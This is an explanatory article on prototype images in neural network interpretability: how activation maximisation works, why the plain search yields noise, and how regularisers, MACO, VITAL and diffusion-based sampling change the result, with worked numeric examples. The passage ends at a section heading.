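# Prototype images of neural network units, their limitations, and how they compare with rules

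## Units, activations and prototypes

A prototype is an input, usually an image, computed to activate a chosen part of an artificial neural network as strongly as possible. The technique belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to find out what trained networks have learned. Many papers call it feature visualisation, or activation maximisation after the search that produces the image. It has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at one orientation. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) present the method as the same idea applied to artificial networks, where finding a stimulus that strongly activates a unit gives a clue to what the unit does. Because researchers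 have access to all of an artificial network's weights, they can compute such a stimulus instead of showing the network images until one produces a strong response.

### From weighted sums to activations

A feedforward network is a stack of layers through which numbers pass in one direction, from input to output. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines it as a layered graph that represents a function from n real numbers to m real numbers. For a network that classifies small greyscale images of digits, n might be 784, one number for each pixel, and m would be 10, one output for each digit.

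The layers consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with 0. What comes out is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small case with no bias and three inputs: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its total is

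(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666,

and ReLU lets this through unchanged. A neighbour in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its total comes to −3.018, and so its activation is 0. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the outputs are good enough for the task. After that the weights stay fixed, and the activations depend only on the input.

A pattern such as an edge can appear anywhere in a picture, so most image networks use convolutional layers, which save weights by applying the same small set, called a filter, at every position. Slides from an MIT course illustrate this with an "image" of a single row of pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, and the filter −1 1 −1. The filter covers three neighbouring pixels at a time, and the weighted sums along the row are −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. After ReLU, the sixth activation is 1 and the rest are 0. This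 filter responds to a 1 with a 0 on either side, but not to the run of three 1s. The eight activations form the filter's activation map. For an ordinary picture, the map is a two-dimensional grid, and the filter has a separate block of weights for each colour or, deeper in the network, for each map in the layer below.

Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" to mean a whole filter, while others mean one position in its map. "Unit" covers both, since it means any element of the network that outputs a number. A single position already outputs one number, but a whole filter's map has to be reduced to one. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) mentions the average and the maximum as the usual ways to do this. In the one-row example, the average is 0.125 and the maximum is 1.

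The choice affects which image is best. Suppose pixels can take any value from 0 to 1. Putting 0 1 0 in the right place fully activates the sixth position, whatever the other seven pixels are. Raising the average over the whole map as far as possible requires repeating the pattern. The row 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 activates four positions, and no row of ten pixels does better. An image computed for a whole filter therefore tends to be full of copies of whatever the filter responds to.

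Most of the examples in this field come from two collections of images. MNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. ImageNet contains photographs. The version researchers generally use has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, many of which are dog breeds.

### Prototypes, real images and heatmaps

The definition goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Write h(x) for the activation of a unit when the network receives the input x. The prototype of that unit is

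x* = arg max h(x), over all inputs x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

A unit's prototype is the input with the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed overall size ρ. Without the size limit, scaling up an input could raise the activation without showing which pattern the unit responds to. For example, multiplying Feucht and Bau's three inputs by ten raises the neuron's activation from 0.666 to 6.66. For a first-layer neuron, the solution is a scaled copy of its own weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so a computer starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation. This search can stop at a peak that is not the highest one, so the resulting image gives the highest activation the search found, which may not be the highest possible.

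The unit can be anywhere in the network. If it is the output for one class, the result is a class prototype. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) gives the example of computing a "typical" 5 from a network trained on MNIST. The same formula works for several units at once if their joint activation replaces h.

Studying a unit takes less computation if you run a whole dataset through the network and keep the real images that activate the unit most, called its top-activating images. Erhan and colleagues considered this first and saw two difficulties: how many images to keep, and how to tell which part of each image was responsible. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives an example of the second difficulty. If the top images for a filter all show a dog with a tennis ball, the filter may respond to the dog, the ball or both. Bykov and colleagues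 found a real case in ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet, where the validation image that most activated the "Siberian husky" output belonged to the class "dogsled". Pictures with several dogs also scored very high, as did some with snowy backgrounds.

A computed image can help here, because nothing drives the search to add snow unless snow raises the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely accompanies the cause. However, a computed image may be very different from any photograph, whereas a photograph is at least an input the network might receive in use. Real images are also diverse, which Olah and colleagues grant is a big advantage.

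Heatmaps show something different from prototypes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made both from the same network. For a class prototype, they began with a blank image and changed it until the score for the class was high. For a heatmap, which they called a saliency map, they took an existing photograph, left it unchanged, and calculated how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score. The pixels with the largest effect were brightest, and often lay on the object itself.

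*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes interpretation from explanation. An interpretation turns an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at. An explanation picks out the features of one example that contributed to the decision about it. On these definitions, a prototype of the class "boat" is an interpretation, and a heatmap over a photograph of a boat is an explanation. The heatmap doesn't show which features the network would use to classify a different boat, and the prototype need not resemble anything the network used to classify the one in the photograph.

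### Two other meanings of the word

In an older and more everyday sense, a "prototype" in machine learning is a typical example from a dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, select such prototypes to summarise a large body of data, and pair them with "criticism", meaning whatever the prototypes fail to capture. *This part looks alike this* (2025) still uses the word in this sense, and recommends prototypes because they correspond to training data and are therefore easy for people to understand. This argument does not apply to computed images, which do not correspond to any training data.

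The word "prototype" can also refer to a working part of a specially built network. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), the network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 because it lies close to a prototypical 3. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to parts of objects in *This Looks Like That*, with a network called ProtoPNet. As Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) describe in *This looks like what?*, ProtoPNet stores a set of vectors, and training ties each vector to the closest patch of a training image so that a person can see what it stands for. Given a new picture, the network compares every patch with every stored vector, keeps the best match for each vector, and adds up these matches with positive weights to score the classes. ProtoPNet needs its stored prototypes to classify anything, whereas a researcher computes a prototype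 in Erhan and colleagues' sense after training, without changing the network.

### One picture for each unit

Before 2009, researchers could already display the weights of a network's first layer as small pictures, because those weights attach directly to pixels. These pictures often resemble strokes or edges. The weights of deeper layers could not be displayed this way, and Erhan and colleagues wanted a picture for any unit in any layer. They used two types of network that learn without labels, and trained them on distorted MNIST digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random starting images.

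Most of the nine runs ended in roughly the same pattern, which surprised the researchers because the mathematics doesn't guarantee a single peak. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced prototypes that looked like pseudo-digits. The researchers then fed each unit's prototype to the other units and found that most prototypes strongly activated their own unit and few others. They concluded that showing the dominant peak "provides a good characterization of what the unit does".

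This is the hope behind the method, and the first evidence for it came from images of fewer than a thousand pixels. Erhan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. When they moved up to patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one answer, and they thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a deep unit as images grew larger. They suggested that convolutional networks might make the approach workable.

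Simonyan and colleagues tried it on a much larger scale four years later. Their network had five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, followed by fully connected layers and an output for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Because the network had learned from labels, they knew in advance which output stood for which class. People could make sense of the resulting class images, although a single image often combined several aspects of a class's appearance.

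In 2017 Olah and colleagues used the method to publish images for every filter of GoogLeNet, a large network that classifies ImageNet images. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the announcement of their article, said the technique could show what every neuron in the network detects. It described early layers as detecting edges and later layers as building these up into textures, patterns and parts of objects. Olah and colleagues were more cautious in the article itself, where they wrote, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding," and doubted that single neurons were always the right things to study.

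*Learned Features* describes a hypothetical network in which every unit stands for one known concept. Someone could check which units feed the "husky" output, find "snow" among them, and know before the network made a mistake that a snowy background might mislead it. This works only if each unit has one meaning and its picture shows that meaning. Someone would also have to look through a large number of pictures, since GoogLeNet has more than 5,000 filters.

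Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, object that even a good prototype only describes units that someone has already chosen, and doesn't help in choosing them. They instead record which units are active (for ReLU, above 0) across a whole dataset of real inputs, and search the record for rules of the form X → Y, meaning that when the units in X are active, those in Y usually are too. If a network spreads a concept over several units, a rule can group them, even where an image of any one of them might mean little. In a small network trained on MNIST, they found a filter whose prototype "looks like a maze" and was uninformative, while the rules for the same filter picked out curves that several digits share. They still used prototypes, but computed one image for a whole group of units that a rule had shown to act together.

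## How a prototype is computed

Erhan and colleagues' definition of a prototype fixes the size of the input. Most later work replaces this limit with a penalty. The prototype is then

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)], over all images x.

Here a(x) is the activation that the image x produces in the target, R(x), usually called a regulariser, is a number that rises as x looks less like a natural image, and λ sets how much R(x) counts. When λ is 0, only the activation matters. When λ is very large, the result is whatever image makes R smallest, and the target hardly affects it.

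### The search loop

The search climbs towards x* by following the gradient, a list with one entry for each pixel value, stating how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the network, layer by layer, just as it does in training. During training the weights change; here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The loop, much as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, runs as follows:

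1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the activation of the target.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, and subtract λ times the gradient of the penalty.
4. Multiply the result by a small step size and add it to the image.
5. Clip any pixel value that has left the allowed range.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a set number of rounds.

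The number of rounds is a practical choice. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used 1,000 for every image in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, while the recipe in *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560. Some versions use a clean-up step instead of an explicit penalty. In each round, they make the image slightly more natural, for example by blurring it, and then add the gradient of the activation. This works even if the clean-up step has no gradient of its own.

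For example, suppose the loop runs on a linear unit with three input pixels and weights (2, −1, 0.5), where each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. The search starts from an even grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the activation is 0.75. The gradient of a linear unit is its weights, so with a step size of 0.1 the first round gives (0.7, 0.4, 0.55) and an activation of 1.275. The first pixel reaches its upper limit of 1 in the third round, the second reaches 0 in the fifth, and the third reaches 1 in the tenth. The search ends at (1, 0, 1), with an activation of 2.5.

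If the pixels can instead take any value, but the input as a whole must have a length of at most 1, the best input is the list of weights divided by its own length, which is about (0.87, −0.44, 0.22). In this picture, the third pixel is a quarter as bright as the first, which matches the ratio of their weights. In the other picture, the two are equally bright. Both are correct answers for the same unit. The picture depends on both the unit and the constraint, and someone who looks only at the picture can't tell which of them is responsible for the brightness of the third pixel.

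### What the search can aim at

The target a(x) can be any number computed from the network's activations. It may be computed from one position in a filter's map, a whole filter (as for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*), or a whole layer. The DeepDream images come from maximising the sum of the squared activations in a layer, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

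Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have no filters of this kind in their main layers. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Zhu and Cangelosi treat each position in the list as a channel and combine its values across all the patches, so the same loop works for both types of network.

A search for a class prototype can maximise either the class's logit, which is the raw score the network computes for it, or its probability. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose three classes have the logits 2, 1 and 0. The first class has a probability of 0.67. If the other two logits both fall to −3, its probability rises to 0.99, although its own logit hasn't changed. A search that maximises the probability can therefore succeed by removing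 evidence for other classes. Olah and colleagues found that maximising logits gave better-looking images, but they weren't sure that this was the reason, since softmax may simply be hard to optimise through.

Nguyen and colleagues find fault with logits too. An image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit will probably also activate the output for "impala", a similar antelope, and may even activate it more, so it doesn't show how the network distinguishes hartebeests from similar animals. They recommend maximising the logarithm of the probability instead. The gradient of the probability itself is multiplied by the probability, so if 1,000 classes start out equally likely, this factor initially makes the gradient a thousand times smaller. Maximising the logarithm removes this factor but still penalises high logits for other classes.

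Groups of units can also be targets. Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "castle" and "candle" outputs together and got something like a castle on fire. Another option, for two similar classes, is to maximise one output while minimising the other. The usual target for a group is the sum of the activations, but a high sum does not prove that the image shows something the units share. An image that drives one unit to 12 and leaves five others at 0 scores the same as an image that drives all six to 2.

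Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used a group target to explain single predictions. For each photograph, they found the six units that contributed most to the network's decision and computed an image that maximised their sum. They then checked whether the network gave this image the class it had predicted for the photograph. It did so 92% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but 11% of the time for a vision transformer. Next, they added a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active units out of a large set, and chose the six units from that set. The figure rose to 99% for the transformer and fell to 83% for ResNet-50. The search method was the same throughout, so a poor prototype may result from the choice of units rather than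 from the search.

### Why the plain search ends in noise

Without a penalty, the loop produces images that strongly activate the unit but show little that a person can recognise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image computed for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static. In signal-processing terms, such an image is full of high frequencies, meaning that brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next.

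One reason the image looks like noise is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values. Suppose that changing a value by 1 changes the activation by 0.01 on average. Moving every value by only 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation then raises it by about 15. Nobody would notice a change of 0.01 in a pixel, and the directions often differ between neighbouring pixels, so the accumulated changes look like noise. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are mostly similar, but nothing in the plain objective favours such similarity.

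The network's structure also adds a pattern. Many convolutional layers save computation by moving their filters two pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide then covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If the weights are all equal, the gradient on pixels 3 and 5 is twice as large as on their neighbours, and each round of the loop strengthens this alternation. Pooling layers, which shrink a map by keeping one number for each small block, have a similar effect. Olah and colleagues consider these effects an important part of the explanation but say that they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

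The noise is closely related to adversarial examples. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of random pixels, a change too slight for a person to care about can make a network label the bus an ostrich. The noisy image is a valid result of the search, because it does activate the unit, often more strongly than any photograph. It shows something true about the network but little about how the unit responds to ordinary pictures, which is what most people computing a prototype want to know.

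### Penalties, blur and jitter

The simplest regularisers act on pixels. A penalty on the overall size of the pixel values keeps them from becoming extreme. Another common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages pixel-level noise.

A smoothness penalty can remove the contrast that a unit responds to, as the three-pixel unit shows. Suppose the pixels stay between 0 and 1, and the penalty subtracts λ times the sum of the two differences between neighbours. The image (1, 0, 1) then scores 2.5 − 2λ, because both differences are 1. The all-white image (1, 1, 1) has no differences and scores 1.5, so it scores higher when λ exceeds 0.5. The prototype then shows the middle pixel fully bright, even though the unit has a negative weight on that pixel.

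Blurring the image in every round is a milder way to get a similar effect, since blur weakens fine detail more than broad shapes. But it also weakens real edges, so some researchers use a bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour and leaves sharp boundaries mostly intact. Others blur the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail can still form, but only if the gradient adds it consistently over many rounds.

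Jitter moves the image by a few random pixels before each update. For example, a unit at one fixed position with the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 gets a total of 2 from the pixels 1 0 1 0. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the unit receives 0 1 0 1 and its total becomes −2. The total for the alternating pattern therefore averages zero over shifts, whereas a unit that responds to a broad bright patch keeps nearly the same activation. As a result, the search moves towards patterns that still activate the unit after small movements. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops off the padding. It repeats these steps with new random amounts in each of the 2,560 rounds.

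### Working with waves instead of pixels

The search in *Feature Visualization* also adjusts waves instead of pixels, and the computer converts the waves into pixels before each pass through the network. The waves come from the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to stripes a single pixel wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall.

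The method also multiplies each wave by a factor w, which is larger for broad waves because they are much stronger than fine ones in photographs. In plain gradient ascent, this factor applies twice, first when the gradient passes back from the image to the adjustable number, and again when the adjusted number becomes part of the image. One step therefore changes a wave in proportion to w². If a broad wave has w = 10 and a fine one has w = 1, equal gradients change the broad wave 100 times as much. The method removes the typical correlations between colours in a similar way.

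These changes to the search are called preconditioning. They affect the route the search takes and the peak it is likely to reach, but not which image has the highest activation. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The images kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that the search was slow and had not yet converged. But preconditioning still reduced the noise when all other regularisers were switched off.

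If the benefit comes only from the route the optimization takes, strong enough high-frequency gradients should overcome it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that this happens. They used the older Fourier method to compute ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, then averaged the magnitudes of the images' waves. The images had far more high-frequency energy than real ImageNet photographs. The researchers had not seen this in older networks such as VGG, and no amount of jitter and rotation removed it in the newer ones.

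Their own method, MACO, searches only over the phases. It measures the average magnitude of each wave over a large set of photographs and gives the prototype exactly these magnitudes. The image is the inverse Fourier transform of r·exp(iφ), where r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ holds the phases. Experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase motivated this choice. The search has half as many numbers to adjust and needs no λ. Each of its 256 rounds uses only two random changes, a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image on average and a little noise. MACO also records which areas received large gradients during the search and can make the rest of the picture transparent.

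Fel and colleagues tested whether other networks recognised the images. VGG16 assigned the intended class to 90% of the MACO images computed from a ResNet, compared with 20% of the older Fourier images. MACO images also helped more than Fourier images did in a test with people.

The researchers then removed the parts of MACO one by one, using a transformer called FlexiViT. The average logit was 5.12 with all parts in place, 5.05 without the transparency, 8.18 when they also dropped the crops, and 11.7 when they dropped the noise as well. Over the same series, the images' distance from real photographs of their class rose steadily from 572 to 707, on a measure based on the network's intermediate layers. In this experiment, the most natural-looking version reached less than half the activation of the least natural one.

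Fixing the magnitudes also limits which images MACO can produce. A unit that responds to fine stripes across the whole picture would be best represented by an image of nothing but stripes, but MACO can't produce one because every image it makes must contain the average amount of every other wave too. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a prototype may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal some features, especially spurious ones that a network has picked up by accident.

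### Generators and reference images

The average spectrum captures little of what makes a photograph look like one, and a neural network can learn much more. In a method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a generator network turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The researchers trained it on ImageNet to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, with an extra training signal that rewards realism. The search then looks for the best code instead of the best pixels:

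h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − R(h)].

G(h) is the image that the generator produces from the code h. The gradient passes back through the network under study and then through the generator. A small change in the code alters the whole picture in a coordinated way, so the search can no longer raise the activation by changing pixels independently. The images had much more lifelike colours and overall structure than those from earlier methods, but they were less varied. A later version improved the variety by learning which codes are realistic and adding noise to the code in every round.

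*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising the activation, and it does not train a generator. The real images are random training photographs from a class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most. The method records their activations in several layers of the network, then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution in every channel.

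VITAL compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel has four positions, and the image under construction gives activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, which might mean three copies of some pattern. A reference photograph gives 0.0, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1, a single strong response. VITAL pairs the highest activation with the highest, the second highest with the second highest, and so on, so the targets for the four positions are 1.0, 0.0, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss is the average squared difference, here 0.185, and nearly all of it comes from the two surplus copies. The search will therefore weaken those two and leave the strongest nearly unchanged. Activation maximisation over a whole filter would have strengthened all three.

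Matching real images shares a problem with top-activating images. If most of the patches that activate a beak detector also contain grass, the method will also optimize for grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates its contribution to the unit under study, before comparing the distributions. Their method takes about 40 seconds to generate an image for a class and two to three minutes for a hidden unit. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds for a class.

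The researchers fed class images back into the ResNet-50 used to compute them. The network classified 99.9% of the VITAL images correctly but only 29.4% of the MACO images, even though MACO had explicitly maximised the logit for the right class. A high logit for one class doesn't stop another from being higher, a problem Nguyen and colleagues had raised on a smaller scale with the hartebeest. VITAL's figure is less surprising, since the method pulls the network's internal activations towards those of real members of the class. A test with CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures to text, is more independent. CLIP matched 66.6% of the VITAL images, 12.9% of the MACO images and 69.1% of real photographs to the right class. People also found the VITAL images easier to understand. However, a VITAL image is slightly different from a prototype in Erhan and colleagues' sense, because it shows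 what a chosen set of real images has in common for the network. A different choice of reference images could change the result.

### A distribution of images instead of one

All these methods trade activation against natural appearance, but each handles the trade in its own way. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a general account. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of a unit. They look for a new distribution q that has an average activation of at least some level m and otherwise stays as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over q of log(q(x)/p(x)), which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The solution is

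q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z.

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is 0 if ordinary images already reach the level m, and grows as m rises. Statisticians call q a tilted version of p because it shifts probability towards images with high activations without ruling out any natural image.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image. Common images don't activate the unit, less common ones give an activation of 2, and rare ones give 4. The tilt changes the share of each kind as follows.

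| Kind of image | Activation | Share at β = 0 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 90% | 43% | 3% |
| Less common | 2 | 9% | 32% | 14% |
| Rare | 4 | 1% | 26% | 84% |
| Average activation | | 0.22 | 1.66 | 3.62 |

Activation maximisation without a penalty would return the rare kind every time, even if its natural share were one in a billion.

Regularised search also fits this account. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as finding the most probable point of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), where exp(−λR(x)) acts as p(x). Choosing any regulariser therefore means assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that certain images are natural. Nguyen and colleagues had given a similar interpretation in their survey, in which a penalty on the squared size of an image corresponds to a bell-shaped distribution centred on the average image.

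Zhou and colleagues also warn that the most probable point of a distribution can be very untypical when there are many dimensions. For a standard bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, the most probable point is the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d away from it. The chance that a sample lies within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64). With 100 dimensions, this is less than one in a million, and images have many thousands of dimensions. By analogy, a uniform grey picture may be the most probable image under a simple model of photographs and still look like none of them. A single optimised image may be just as unrepresentative of the images that activate a unit.

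Their method therefore draws several samples from the tilted distribution using a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step the model estimates the final clean image. The method computes the unit's activation for this estimate and nudges the current noisy image in the direction that would raise the activation. The nudge is proportional to β and is switched off while the activation exceeds a preset limit. No retraining is necessary. The researchers call the method energy-guided because the activation plays the role of an energy, a term borrowed from physics. The method only approximates the ideal distribution, and it is slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimisation.

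One test of the method used DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, and units from a type of sparse autoencoder. For one unit, the method generated 2,000 images at each of three guidance strengths. As guidance increased, the unit's average activation rose from 6.17 to 10.28 to 16.17. The images' distance from unguided images, on a standard measure of the difference between two image collections, rose from 29.7 to 49.5 to 64.7. Two unguided collections differed by only 0.32. As the theory predicts, collections with higher average activation were further from the natural distribution.

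Even at similar activations, the choice of method affects how natural the images look. For 100 random units, the researchers tuned the methods to similar activations, about 16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for energy-guided diffusion. The diffusion images scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of picture quality, and the MACO images 0.42. More natural-looking images can therefore activate these units about as strongly, but they may not describe the units better, because a model trained on photographs tends to make good-looking pictures whatever it is guided by.

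### How much of the picture comes from the prior

A prior is what a method assumes about natural images before it uses the unit's responses. A strong prior may add features that the viewer then attributes to the unit. If a generator was trained on thousands of dog photos and the unit responds only to brown fur, the search may return a complete dog with eyes, ears and a lawn behind it. Olah and colleagues raised this problem for learned priors in 2017. Fel and colleagues go further and say that such methods make it impossible to separate what the network contributed from what the generator did. They also left learned priors out of their comparison because a generator forces images to look natural, so it would automatically score best on measures of naturalness.

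Nguyen and colleagues accept the risk, but they have evidence that their generator doesn't simply override the network. They trained a copy of CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the prototypes they computed for it with a generator came out in the swapped colours. In another experiment, they searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. A generator that filled in whatever normally goes with a scene might well have added the bird. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

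The second case is more persuasive because a test on a real photograph confirmed what the computed images had suggested. But both cases involve large, obvious features, namely a swapped colour scheme that affects every pixel and a missing bird. We can't tell from either case whether the shape of an ear in a prototype comes from the unit or from the generator.

Zhou and colleagues give two other reasons for using natural images as the reference. People can readily inspect them, and the network under study was built to represent them. To test how much the prior matters, they replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces. The score for picture quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, though a second quality measure hardly changed (6.78 against 6.74). They conclude that viewers should interpret the images relative to the chosen prior. However, the comparison measures only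 quality. Testing which parts of the picture stay the same when the prior changes would be more informative, since those parts are more likely to come from the unit.

Simple priors also shape the image. The smoothness penalty turned a dark pixel white in the three-pixel example, and MACO's fixed magnitudes rule out a picture of pure stripes. But the effects of simple priors are easier to work out in advance than those of learned priors, because nobody can list everything a generator has learned about dogs. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that affects the network's output but looks unnatural to people. One example is the static that activates the "bell pepper" output, which a researcher can find only by running the search without the prior.

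## Why some prototypes look like mazes

Some prototypes are hard to interpret even though they are much more orderly than static. One is the maze that Fischer and colleagues got for filter 2 in the first convolutional layer of their MNIST digit classifier. According to their supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, the filters in this layer are 3 pixels wide and 3 high. Filter 2 therefore covers only nine pixels at a time, so it can't detect a path that winds across a 28 × 28 image.

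Fischer and colleagues do not explain where the maze comes from. The explanation below is an inference from simple mathematics and research on related patterns, and they did not test it on their filter.

### Why a plain sum gives no pattern

Fischer and colleagues don't say how they combined the filter's responses into a single number to maximise. They built the network with the software library Keras. A common Keras recipe, from *Visualizing what convnets learn* (fchollet, 2020), maximises the filter's average activation over all positions except those at the border.

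Suppose the responses are plain weighted sums, with no ReLU. As the filter moves across the image one pixel at a time, each pixel away from the border meets every weight exactly once. Its total contribution is its own value times the sum of the weights, so

sum of responses = (sum of weights) × (sum of pixel values).

If the weights add up to 2, the best image is all white. If they add up to −2, it is all black, and if they add up to 0, every image scores 0. Except near the border, rearranging the pixels doesn't change the score, so the search doesn't favor stripes or curves. Pixels near the border are multiplied by only some of the weights, which could add a frame at most two pixels thick.

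A pattern therefore requires a nonlinear step, one that treats strong responses differently from weak or negative ones. ReLU is one such step. Squaring the responses, as DeepDream does, is another and is easier to analyse.

### How squared responses make stripes

Pixel values here run from −1 for black to 1 for white, with 0 as mid-grey. If x is the list of pixels and M is the matrix that applies the filter at every position, then Mx is the list of responses. The sum of the squared responses is xᵀMᵀMx, and its gradient is 2MᵀMx. Multiplying the responses by Mᵀ scales a copy of the filter's weights by each response and adds it to the pixels that the filter covered at that position.

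The sum of squares is a convex function, which means that it never falls below any of its tangents. Some image made entirely of black and white pixels therefore reaches its highest possible value. Instead of taking small steps, the search can jump between such images with the rule

x ← sign(MᵀMx).

Each round turns a pixel white if its entry in MᵀMx is positive and black if it is negative. This maximizes the tangent within the pixel limits. The true score is never below the tangent, so no round can lower the score.

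A single row of pixels is enough to show what the rule does. The filter (1, 1, −1, −1) responds to two light pixels followed by two dark ones. Applying M and then Mᵀ has the same effect as applying one longer filter, or kernel, made by multiplying the original filter by shifted copies of itself. With no shift, the products add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. With a shift of one pixel they add up to 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, with two to −2, and with three to −1. The kernel is

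(−1, −2, 1, 4, 1, −2, −1).

A pixel's new value is four times its current value, plus the values of its immediate neighbours, minus twice the values of the pixels two places away, minus the values of those three places away.

We can apply this to the repeating row + + − −. For the first + in a pair, the pixel itself contributes 4. Its immediate neighbours are − and +, which cancel. The pixels two places away are both −, so subtracting each of them twice adds 4, and the pixels three places away cancel. The total is 8, so the pixel stays white. The second + also gets 8 and both − pixels get −8, so the row's pattern stays the same.

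The rule can also create stripes where there were none. Below, it starts from a grey row with one white pixel. Dots mark grey pixels, and a pixel whose total is 0 becomes or stays grey.

```
Start     . . . . . . . . . + . . . . . . . . .
Round 1   . . . . . . − − + + + − − . . . . . .
Round 2   . . . + + . − − + + + − − . + + . . .
Round 3   − − − + + − − − + + + − − − + + − − −
```

The stripes are two or three pixels wide, although the starting row contained no stripes. Their width comes from the kernel. If the row is a smooth wave that repeats every P pixels, the kernel leaves its shape unchanged and multiplies its strength by

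4 + 2 cos(2π/P) − 4 cos(4π/P) − 2 cos(6π/P).

This factor is 0 for an evenly coloured row, 8 for a wave that repeats every four pixels, about 9.5 for five, 9 for six and 6.8 for eight. The differences build up in an ordinary gradient search with small steps. With a step size of 0.05, ten rounds multiply the five-pixel wave by about 780, the four-pixel wave by about 360 and the eight-pixel wave by about 180, as long as no pixel has reached its limit. The initial random noise contains a little of every wave, and the five-pixel wave soon dominates. Its light and dark halves are each 2.5 pixels wide, so a row of whole pixels can only approximate them with stripes two and three pixels wide.

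### Turing patterns

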